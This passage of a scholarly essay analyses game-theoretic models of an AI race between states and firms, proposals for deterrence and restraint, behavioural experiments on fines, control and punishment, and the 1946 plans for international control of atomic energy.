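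Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint of May 2026, allow for this. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Their two states each choose to race or to pause, and four variables affect the choice:

- The capability gap is the lead of the state in front.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
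- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states, and the model measures it against the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, makes the result of the race less predictable.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of over 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent, while median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement within the range of these estimates, none of which measures the extra danger that comes from racing.

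The four variables produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so harmful that each state pauses whatever the other does. In Preemption, both race, and this is most likely when the two states are nearly level. In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it.

In a simplified case, two equal states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races is sure to beat one that pauses. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*. If the winner raced, there is a 0.15 probability of a catastrophe, which is worth −*C* to both.

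If both states pause, each expects 1 − *W*/2. A state that races while the other pauses expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*. With *W* = 1, pausing together gives each state 0.5, so neither gains by racing alone if *C* exceeds about 2.3. With *W* = 0.7, pausing together gives each state 0.65, and the threshold for *C* falls to about 1.3.

The table gives a state's payoffs for *C* = 2, which lies between the two thresholds.

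| The state's choice | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1: pause | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| *W* = 1: race | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| *W* = 0.7: pause | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| *W* = 0.7: race | 0.55 | 0.25 |

In the upper half, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the lower half, the loser keeps 0.3 instead of nothing, and a state that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too.

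But racing together is still an equilibrium in the lower half. A state that pauses alone gives up its chance of winning and still faces the 15 per cent risk, because its rival wins and brings the risk on both of them. With *W* = 0.7, pausing alone lowers a state's expected payoff by about 0.3 whatever the value of *C*, because a catastrophe takes the same amount from a lone pauser as from a racer. Each state therefore needs a reason to trust that the other will pause.

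Letting the loser keep more has the same effect as weakening the wish to dominate, because both reduce *W*. An ambitious state with a guaranteed share of the benefits would make the same choices as a state with modest ambitions. Channelling therefore has a practical advantage, because a treaty can specify a share of profits or medicines, but nobody can inspect how ambitious a state is.

The model also supports Schmookler's point about reaching only one party. Suppose *C* is 2 and one state has become so mild that its *W* is 0.1, while its rival's remains 1. The rival races whatever the mild state does. The mild state then expects 0.47 if it pauses and 0.51 if it races, so it races too. The difference is small, so a little conscience or a small subsidy might make it pause, but the rival would still race.

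### Luck, laggards and what a pause means

The simplified case assumes that a racer always beats a pauser, but pausing becomes easier when Roussel and colleagues make the result less certain. For equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, their formulas give the racer an 82 per cent chance of beating a pauser. A joint pause then holds once *C* exceeds about 1.6, and above about 8.9 a state would pause even if its rival raced. With *σ* = 0.2, the racer's chance falls to 68 per cent and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Trust is unnecessary above the higher threshold, because a state that pauses may still win and so prevent the catastrophe.

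Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but one side always wins in their equations, so *σ* measures how much the race depends on luck. Because one side wins even when both states pause, the moratorium they model is slower, perfectly safe development. A permanent ban, or a pause that left some danger, would have different payoffs.

An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose that *σ* = 0.1, *W* = 1 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. At *C* = 2 the leader prefers to pause, because it would still probably win. The state behind can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless *C* exceeds about 3.6. This is the situation in Subversion.

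*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants who lagged behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also took account of their opponent's previous choices, which fits the idea that restraint depends on trust. However, a participant in a game risks far less than a head of government and has no generals or voters to answer to.

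### Races in which rivals can respond

Real rivals can change speed many times, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for a slower pace that September. Each of two firms can choose any speed from zero to its maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's AI is beyond what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about this loss and not about the disaster's other effects, so the model is used to study how much restraint self-interest alone can produce.

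Whether firms race or keep a safe pace depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping a safe pace are both equilibria. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, so racing at all times is not an equilibrium.

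In one example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both kept to a safe pace. But against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it keeps racing to avoid a loss of about 1.5 per cent.

Two firms can avoid a race if each agrees to keep to the safe pace and to race forever if the other breaks away. This threat can fail if breaches take too long to detect. A company that keeps new models hidden for months before release, for example, can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for a range of intermediate hazards, pacing fails once the detection delay exceeds a certain length. At high hazards pacing survives any delay, and at low hazards it fails even with prompt detection.

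Information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. It is useful here because teams can respond to each other and punish cheating. AI development takes years and companies release models often, so the case for openness seems stronger, except perhaps near the end of a race, when there might be no time left to respond.

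Milder competition does not always help in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.6 whenever AI is ahead of safety, and *β* falls from 1 to 0.5, so each firm's progress hurts the other less. The lower cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the firms can no longer sustain a safe pace, because racing side by side has become more profitable for both. Firms that care less about beating a rival still want to profit, and that motive alone can cause a race when they ignore most of the harm they might do.

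### Beliefs, guesses and leaders

The models depend on what governments believe about *C*, the loss from a catastrophe, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose *C* is really 5, but one of two equal states thinks it is 1. In the simplified case with *W* = 1, if the other state pauses, the mistaken state expects 0.70 from racing and only 0.50 from pausing, so it races. The other state knows the real figure but still loses more by pausing alone than by racing, so one government's mistake is enough to make both race.

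Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They cite a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration about AI's dangers that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But a government may not prioritise what worries voters. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it.

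The payoffs are also guesses. In the simplified case, a joint pause holds once *C* exceeds *W*/(2*p*) − 1, where *p* is the risk from racing. With *W* = 1, the threshold is about 2.3 at a 15 per cent risk, but 9 at 5 per cent and about 0.7 at 30 per cent. Each of these risks is close to a figure in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite. The model can show that a selfish state might want a moratorium, but not whether the United States or China should want one now.

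It also treats each country as a single person. A president who faces an election in two years may gain popularity from a lead in AI, while the catastrophe, if it comes, may fall in a successor's term. Such a leader acts as though *W* were higher and *C* lower than they are for the country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem of games within games. Hamilton's argument for re-election is relevant because leaders who expect to stay in office have more reason to care about later damage, though they also have more reason to want the power that victory would bring.

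The works that favour restraint also have overlapping authors. Dung co-wrote three of them, including Roussel and colleagues' preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. Two of the preprint's other authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The choice of 15 per cent deserves more suspicion than the algebra, which readers can check.

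### Threatening a rival's data centres

A state that cannot trust its rival to pause might try to frighten the rival into pausing. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed this kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. The proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence, but the attack would come before the rival had its decisive weapon.

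An invented extension of the simplified case shows how much damage threatened sabotage must do to deter racing. With *W* = 1 and *C* = 1, a state expects 0.70 if it races while the other pauses, and 0.50 if it pauses too. Suppose the other state responds to racing with sabotage that works half the time and returns the two to an even footing. Racing is still worth 0.60, because sabotage only removes the racer's advantage. To deter racing, successful sabotage must also inflict a further loss of more than 0.2, a fifth of the value of a safe win. If sabotage works only one time in five, that loss must exceed 0.8.

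It is uncertain whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might do more damage, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They cite two critical papers, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The threat of an attack would not deter either side if neither believed the other would carry it out.

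The threat would become more believable if a rival's AI were visibly and quickly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But the evidence is unlikely to be so clear. A state that misreads a rival's progress could attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Preparations for sabotage also look much like preparations for war, so deterrence would worsen the security dilemma it was meant to contain.

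Analysts also disagree about how likely such an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, among those who think it least likely. The proposal's supporters face a difficulty because states' willingness to attack strengthens deterrence but also makes false alarms more dangerous.

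### Showing restraint

A state can also try to make its rival less afraid of losing. Patell and Guest study how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. In the simplified case, such a promise lowers *W* for the rival, and with it the level of *C* at which the rival would join a pause, but only if the rival believes the promise.

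A government that plans conquest can make the same promise as easily as one that does not. One answer is a costly signal, an act that an aggressive state would lose too much by imitating. A government may "tie its hands", for example by making a public pledge that voters and allies will punish it for breaking.

Patell and Guest see two difficulties with such signals, one of which they call the power shift problem. An aggressive state could keep its promise until it had overwhelming power and then break it, because the gains would far exceed any damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and the adversary might have no later chance to retaliate. The adversary fears ending up like the creatures Hume describes, who are too weak to make us feel their resentment.

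The other is the type shift problem, which is that intentions change. A new president may not share their predecessor's aims, and the same president may want more as more becomes attainable. Russell thought that power increases the love of power, and a rival who agreed with him would discount even a sincere promise.

A firmer method is to make the harmful act difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They consider, among other options, hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities and rules in a model's specification that protect other countries' sovereignty. Hardware limits seem more reassuring than written rules, because whoever writes a specification can rewrite it. Some of their stronger ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

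A promise of restraint can be useful without being fully convincing. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it first, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Suppose the rival gives the first an even chance, and each of the others an even chance if the one before it is true. It then sees a one in eight chance of being destroyed. A signal that cut only the last chance from a half to a quarter would reduce the total to one in sixteen, which might be low enough to dissuade the rival from attacking. The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

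Patell and Guest argue that restraint is in America's own interest because a preventive war would be so damaging. Restraint requires a leading state to give up the option of destroying its rivals, which is a sacrifice only for a government that wanted that option. But a government that wanted it would have the strongest reason to fake restraint, and its rivals know this.

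## Experiments on fines, payments, control and power

In models of races, each side's motives are fixed. But laws and bargains may change the motives of the people they apply to. Hume advised lawmakers to suppose every man a knave, and if they follow his advice, people who were not knaves may begin to act like knaves. Economists and psychologists have looked for this effect in day-care centres, surveys and laboratory games played for money.

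### Fines that became prices

When parents at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, arrived after closing time, a teacher had to wait with their children. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals at ten centres over 20 weeks. After four weeks without a fine, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels, just under $3, for each child whose parent came at least ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

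Late arrivals at the six centres with a fine averaged 8 a week per centre before it began, about 16 while it applied and about 19 after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, they fell slightly, from 10 to about 8. Even at 19 a week, parents were late for only about one collection in nine at a centre with 34 children. The 10-shekel fine was close to the market rate for the extra care, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

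Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not decide between them. In one, parents did not know at first how the owner would react to lateness, because their contract did not mention it. She might even have expelled a child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Parents tested this over a few weeks, found it was true, and remembered it after the fine was removed. On this account, they were just as selfish before the fine as after it.

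The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Only this explanation involves crowding out, the weakening of moral or civic motives by a payment, fine or control meant to reinforce them. Suppose a parent's guilt about being late deters him as much as losing 25 shekels would. Without a fine, he comes late only if the extra time is worth more than 25 shekels to him. If a fine of 10 shekels removes the guilt, he comes late whenever the time is worth more than 10. The fine would have to exceed 25 shekels to make him come late less often than he did without it. If the owner abolishes the fine and the guilt does not return, neither deters him from coming late.

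A laboratory experiment by Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, supports the second explanation. Participants took money for doing a task, but could break the agreement, keep the money and leave a partner with extra work. Some faced no fine for this, some a small fine, and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. The partner received any fine. Average performance was the same in all three cases because fines made selfish people more likely to do the work and public-spirited people less likely to do it. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, nobody could regard it as compensation for the partner, and the public-spirited people did more of the work.

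This result is a problem for liability law, which makes wrongdoers compensate their victims. It is less of a problem for the charge on dangerous research that Farquhar and colleagues proposed, as long as the charge equals the expected harm. A laboratory that paid the charge and went ahead would be using the scheme as intended. Crowding out does damage when the price is too low, and nobody could afford to compensate for all the harm of a pandemic.

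The Haifa result has proved hard to repeat. In an online survey describing the same situation, respondents said they would be late less often if fined, and the effect disappeared once the fines ended. The survey measured only what people said they would do, but a French city that fined late parents also got a different result from Haifa's. The city had involved parents in planning the fine, explained how lateness affected staff, based the charge on the length of the delay and the family's income, and kept exclusion as a last resort. Parents there were unlikely to have believed that the city was selling extra hours or that a fine was the harshest penalty they could face.

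### Paying people to accept a burden

The British social scientist Richard Titmuss claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. Economists generally expected payment to give donors another motive without weakening their altruism. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested the two views in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). In the spring of 1993 they asked 305 people in a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their own community, and 50.8 per cent said yes. They then asked the same people to suppose that parliament had decided to pay every resident 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs a year. Acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent.

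These were large sums, since the respondents' median household income was 5,250 francs a month. The amount made no significant difference, which suggests that money itself put people off. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance also fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in a second survey of 206 residents.

However, people could say yes to an interviewer without committing to anything, and since the same people answered both questions, some may have taken the second as a hint that the site was worse than they had thought. More recent evidence suggests the opposite of what the survey found. In a randomised choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that the prospect of a repository nearby made people less willing to accept nuclear power. They concluded that some people want the electricity without the burden, and that economic incentives reduced this free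 riding.

Studies of actual donations and vaccinations have also had mixed results. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, offered Swedish students about $7 to take the health examination needed to become a donor. The offer reduced the share of women who agreed from about 52 to 30 per cent but had no significant effect on men. When women could give the money to charity, about 53 per cent agreed. But Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013) reviewed field evidence in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* and found that 18 of the 19 rewards studied had increased donations.

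The strongest evidence against crowding out comes from a Covid-19 vaccine trial in Sweden, where randomly offering some people about $24 to get a first dose raised vaccination. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues then checked official records and surveyed participants, and could rule out even small harm to later vaccination, morals or trust (*Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, 2023). Because the experiment was large and involved a decision that mattered, it deserves more weight than answers about a hypothetical payment for a waste site.

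### Control as a sign of distrust

Channelling through payment leaves people free to refuse, whereas suppression usually adds supervision, which may offend those who would have behaved well without it. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this with a two-person game. An agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who had none and received double whatever the agent gave. The principal first chose whether to require a minimum gift. A selfish agent would give the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who believed in Hume's maxim would always require one.

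| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift if the principal left the agent free | Average gift if the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 27 | 25 |

Weak control halved the average gift, while strong control cost the principal very little. Most agents who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw control as a sign of distrust. Many people seem to expect this reaction, since about half or more of the principals chose not to impose the minimum.

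*The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment and classes the result as mixed. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) ran the low and medium levels of control with four new groups of students, 476 people in all. Some agents again gave less under control, but usually too few to make control a bad choice for the principal.

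Katrin Schmelz studied the same reaction outside the laboratory by asking nearly 4,800 Germans in 2020 how willingly they would follow Covid-19 measures. In *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (2021), she reported that people were less willing to accept several measures if the government enforced them than if they were voluntary. The difference was greatest for vaccination and among people who distrusted public institutions. The answers were again stated intentions. A government can enforce a rule on people who resent it, but their resentment matters when the government cannot see whether they comply.

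### When incentives and civic motives work together

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), the economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments. Incentives often weakened civic motives, an effect called crowding out, and less often strengthened them. They distinguished categorical crowding out, which results from the mere presence of an incentive, from marginal crowding out, which grows with the incentive's size. The Swiss waste survey is an example of the categorical kind. A bigger incentive can overcome a categorical effect, because the loss of moral motivation doesn't grow with the incentive.

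Bowles and Polanía-Reyes described four ways in which an incentive can change people's behaviour apart from altering their costs:

- It gives information about whoever imposed it, for example that a principal distrusts the agent.
- It suggests what kind of situation people are in, so that they treat a favour as a purchase.
- It threatens their sense of autonomy, and some people resist being controlled even when they agree with the aim.
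- It affects the preferences that people acquire over time as they learn from others.

The first three can operate within minutes and may disappear when the incentive does. The fourth is closest to the claim that institutions built for knaves produce knaves, but it is the hardest to test, because people acquire their lasting values over years and experiments usually last an hour or two.

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 2000) describes an experiment in rural Colombia that came a little closer to real government. Villagers who used local forests played a game in which they decided how much time to spend gathering firewood. Everyone would do better if everyone gathered less. Some groups faced a limit with a fine for exceeding it, but the experimenters inspected so rarely that a selfish player would still exceed it. These groups held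 back at first, then gathered more and more. Groups whose members could talk to each other but faced no fine did better. The weak rule had apparently replaced the villagers' concern for the group without giving them enough reason to fear punishment.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes did not conclude that governments should avoid incentives. Ireland's small tax on plastic shopping bags, introduced in 2002, reduced their use by over 90 per cent within weeks. The government had first run a publicity campaign about litter, so shoppers could see the tax as a public judgement on waste. In Haifa, by contrast, a brief notice announced the fine and gave little moral reason for it. A fine seems less likely to crowd out civic motives when people understand whom the act harms and believe the authority is acting on their behalf.

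### Punishing those who do not contribute

Economists usually study suppression by punishment with a public-goods game. Four people each receive 20 units of money and decide how many to put into a common project. Each unit contributed pays 0.4 to every member, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one person free rides by contributing nothing while the others contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the other three get 24 each. If all four free ride, each ends with 20.

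In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what everyone had contributed. Among people who stayed in the same group, more than four-fifths contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while more than half contributed nothing in the last round without it.

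Players who stay in the same group might punish free riders to profit from better behaviour later. Fehr and Gächter ruled out this motive in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) by regrouping 240 students so that nobody met the same person twice. Each unit a student spent on punishment took three from the person punished. A free rider who held back all 20 units saved 12, so four units of punishment cancelled the gain and a fifth turned it into a loss. A selfish player would never pay to punish, because the benefit would go to strangers in later groups, yet 84 per cent of the students did so at least once.

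Suppression in these games therefore depends on people who are not selfish. They punished partly out of anger, so a hostile passion can support cooperation, but it can also be destructive. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 participants, mostly students, in 16 cities. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, players often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some were probably taking revenge for earlier punishment. When players could punish, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 units in Boston to under 6 in Athens. This antisocial punishment was more common where surveys found weaker norms against tax evasion and benefit fraud, and where the rule of law was weaker. A comparison of 16 mostly student samples cannot show whether weak institutions cause such behaviour or result from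 it.

*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013), a later analysis of many such experiments, supports the finding that social conditions matter. It found that punishment raised cooperation more where people trusted one another more. This is a problem for Hobbes, who wanted punishment to make peace possible among people with no trust at all.

Punishment can also provoke retaliation, which is a more serious problem between states than between students in an experiment. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players strike back at those who had punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, people became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. These groups ended up poorer than groups with no punishment. Courts avoid this problem because the people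 they punish usually can't punish them back, but a state that sabotaged a rival's data centres would have no such protection.

Even effective punishment costs both sides money. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) showed in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* that this expense can be worthwhile if groups last long enough. Groups with punishment earned more than groups without it in games of 50 rounds, but not in games of ten. In the longer games, players seldom had to punish anyone after the early rounds, because the threat was enough. A short experiment can therefore make punishment look worse than it would be in a lasting institution, provided that the group survives the expensive early period.

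### Does power corrupt, or attract the corruptible?

Somebody must hold the power to inspect and punish. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues studied how such power affects people. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide money. Leaders set the payments for themselves and their followers, and could raise their own earnings by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. Leaders had either one follower or three, and some had more of these options than others.

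In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders took more of these harmful options when they had more followers or more freedom of choice. The researchers assigned power at random, so this is evidence that power itself changed behaviour. Power may not have changed the leaders' motives, however, because having more of it made the same greed more profitable.

The second experiment followed 240 participants over repeated decisions. Those who had scored as more honest on a test behaved better at first, but this did not last as the game went on. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both more power and more testosterone. The researchers measured testosterone but did not alter it, so some other difference between people may explain its link with corruption. The decline among the more honest participants is a problem for access control, which often relies on checking people's character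 before they start a job.

Some people also want power for its own sake. In *Preferences for Power* (2020), Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman offered participants a choice between earning more and deciding how much somebody else would earn. A substantial minority gave up money to make that decision, although it brought them no other benefit. These participants chose power over money, contrary to Keynes's hope that money-making would keep such people away from power over others.

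Whether positions of power attract dishonest people appears to depend on the position. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked Indian university students to roll a die in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want a government job. Among government nurses, high reports also predicted absence from work without a valid reason. But *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) used a similar test in Denmark and found that students who wanted public jobs were more honest than the rest. Denmark has little corruption, so a public job there offers few illicit gains, and dishonest students preferred better-paid private work.

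This supports Madison's concern with how people gain office as well as what they can do in it. If a position offers unchecked gains, people who want them will apply, and any checks will have to work on a worse group of candidates. Worstall's preference for private owners has the same problem, because control of a very powerful technology would attract people who want to benefit from it themselves.

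### Drugs that might change moral behaviour

Persson and Savulescu's case for moral bioenhancement depends on a treatment that makes people behave better. Serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, has been one candidate. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior* (2010), Crockett, Clark and colleagues gave thirty healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin's effects. Compared with a placebo, the drug made them more likely to condemn harming one person directly to save several others. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing.

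In a later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine* (2015), Crockett and her colleagues let people trade money against real but moderate electric shocks. To spare a stranger, people on a placebo gave up about 44 pence per shock and people on citalopram about 73 pence. The citalopram group also gave up more to spare themselves, 60 pence per shock instead of 35. The drug seems to have made people more averse to harm in general, without making them care more about strangers in particular.

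A drug that makes people more averse to harm could weaken the punishment on which cooperation depends, even if that aversion sounds useful in anyone who controls a weapon. People who reject an unfair offer punish greed at their own expense, as the angry students did in Zurich. Someone who refuses to harm one person to save several might also hesitate to shoot a terrorist about to release a virus. Persson and Savulescu wanted to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice, but citalopram may have increased one at the expense of the other.

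Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once seemed more promising. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) gave men a nasal spray before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger who might keep it. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 45 per cent entrusted the maximum, compared with 21 per cent of the 29 given a placebo, a difference of only seven people.

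Several later attempts failed to find the effect. The most thorough was *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020), for which Declerck, Boone and colleagues published their plan in advance. The team included Ernst Fehr, who had also worked on the original study. They tested 677 men, more than ten times the number of investors in the original study, and found that oxytocin did not increase trust overall. The first result was therefore probably due to chance, or at best depended on conditions nobody has identified.

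Even if oxytocin worked, it might not reduce the motives for war. De Dreu, Greer and colleagues (2010) reported in *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism* that it made men more generous to their own group and readier to defend that group against a threatening rival, though not readier to attack without provocation. This result comes from the same period of small oxytocin studies and needs similar caution. The finding matches Freud's observation that a sense of community can coexist with hostility to outsiders. In the security dilemma, defensive aggression between frightened groups is enough to start a war.

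### From small games to dangerous technology

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) reports ultimatum games played in poor villages in north-east India for up to 20,000 rupees, more than a year's income for many of the players. Players often rejected low offers when the stakes were small, but almost everyone accepted them at the highest stakes. People may therefore be less willing to punish unfairness when they would lose a great deal by doing so, as a country would if it attacked a nuclear power that had broken an agreement.

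Experience in high office may have the opposite effect. *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) studied 102 people who had worked on international diplomacy or policy strategy for an average of 21 years. They rejected low offers more often than students did, and the more experienced among them made higher demands. The sums were small, so the results don't show how they would act in a crisis. But they cast doubt on models in which a state accepts any treaty that leaves it slightly better off. A rival state offered a tenth of the benefits of AI might refuse out of resentment, even if racing would leave it worse off.

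Fehr and the economist John List ran one of the few experiments with chief executives, in Costa Rica. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (2004), the executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than students. Both groups were least trustworthy when a partner threatened to fine them for giving back too little money, and most trustworthy when the partner could have threatened a fine but chose not to. A regulator might likewise get more cooperation by keeping strong powers in reserve, though these executives played as individuals, without shareholders pressing them to win.

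States and companies decide as groups, and Hume suspected that groups behave worse than their members. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) combined many experiments in *Beyond the group mind* and found that groups generally competed more fiercely with each other than individuals did. A measure that restrains a single student may therefore be too weak for a cabinet or a board, even if its members are no worse than the student.

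Crowding out probably matters little where inspectors can count what they are looking for and the penalty is large. The 120-point game supports this, since the principal lost almost nothing by setting a high minimum. Crowding out matters more where safety depends on what people choose to report. A virologist may be the only person who knows that an experiment has produced something unexpectedly dangerous, and under the US policy of 2026 she is also the person who attests that her work is safe. If occasional audits make her feel distrusted but seldom catch anyone, they could make her less candid without deterring dishonest researchers.

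## Case histories of nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer

Governments have no experimenter to enforce the rules, as subjects in a laboratory do. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, and it had dropped two on Japanese cities five months earlier.

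### Taking uranium out of national hands

The committee appointed five consultants. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, three others were company executives, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, ran a public power authority. The consultants set out to design a system of inspection but decided that it would not work as the main safeguard. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and the committee's head, Dean Acheson.

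A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so an inspector would have to find out what a government intended to do with it. The consultants thought that if rival nations ran such reactors, a ban backed only by good faith and policing would encourage them to cheat. They proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Nations would keep safer work, such as research with radioactive tracers. Any government that opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for, and the consultants called this a "red light".

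The plan applied access control to whole nations, but it also relied on scientists' curiosity. The authority would do research and build power reactors, because the consultants doubted that good scientists would join or stay if it only policed other people. Without good scientists, it would soon fail to recognise new ways of cheating.

The plan at first required little of the United States, which would reveal what it knew in stages and could go on making bombs after the authority opened. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

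The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept international ownership but added punishments that no great power could veto. Baruch reckoned that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, too soon for long debates. The United States would dispose of its own bombs only once the controls were working. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

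Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The Americans thought they needed the bomb because they were bringing their troops home while Soviet troops remained in Europe. The Soviet Union had no bomb of its own to counter the American one.

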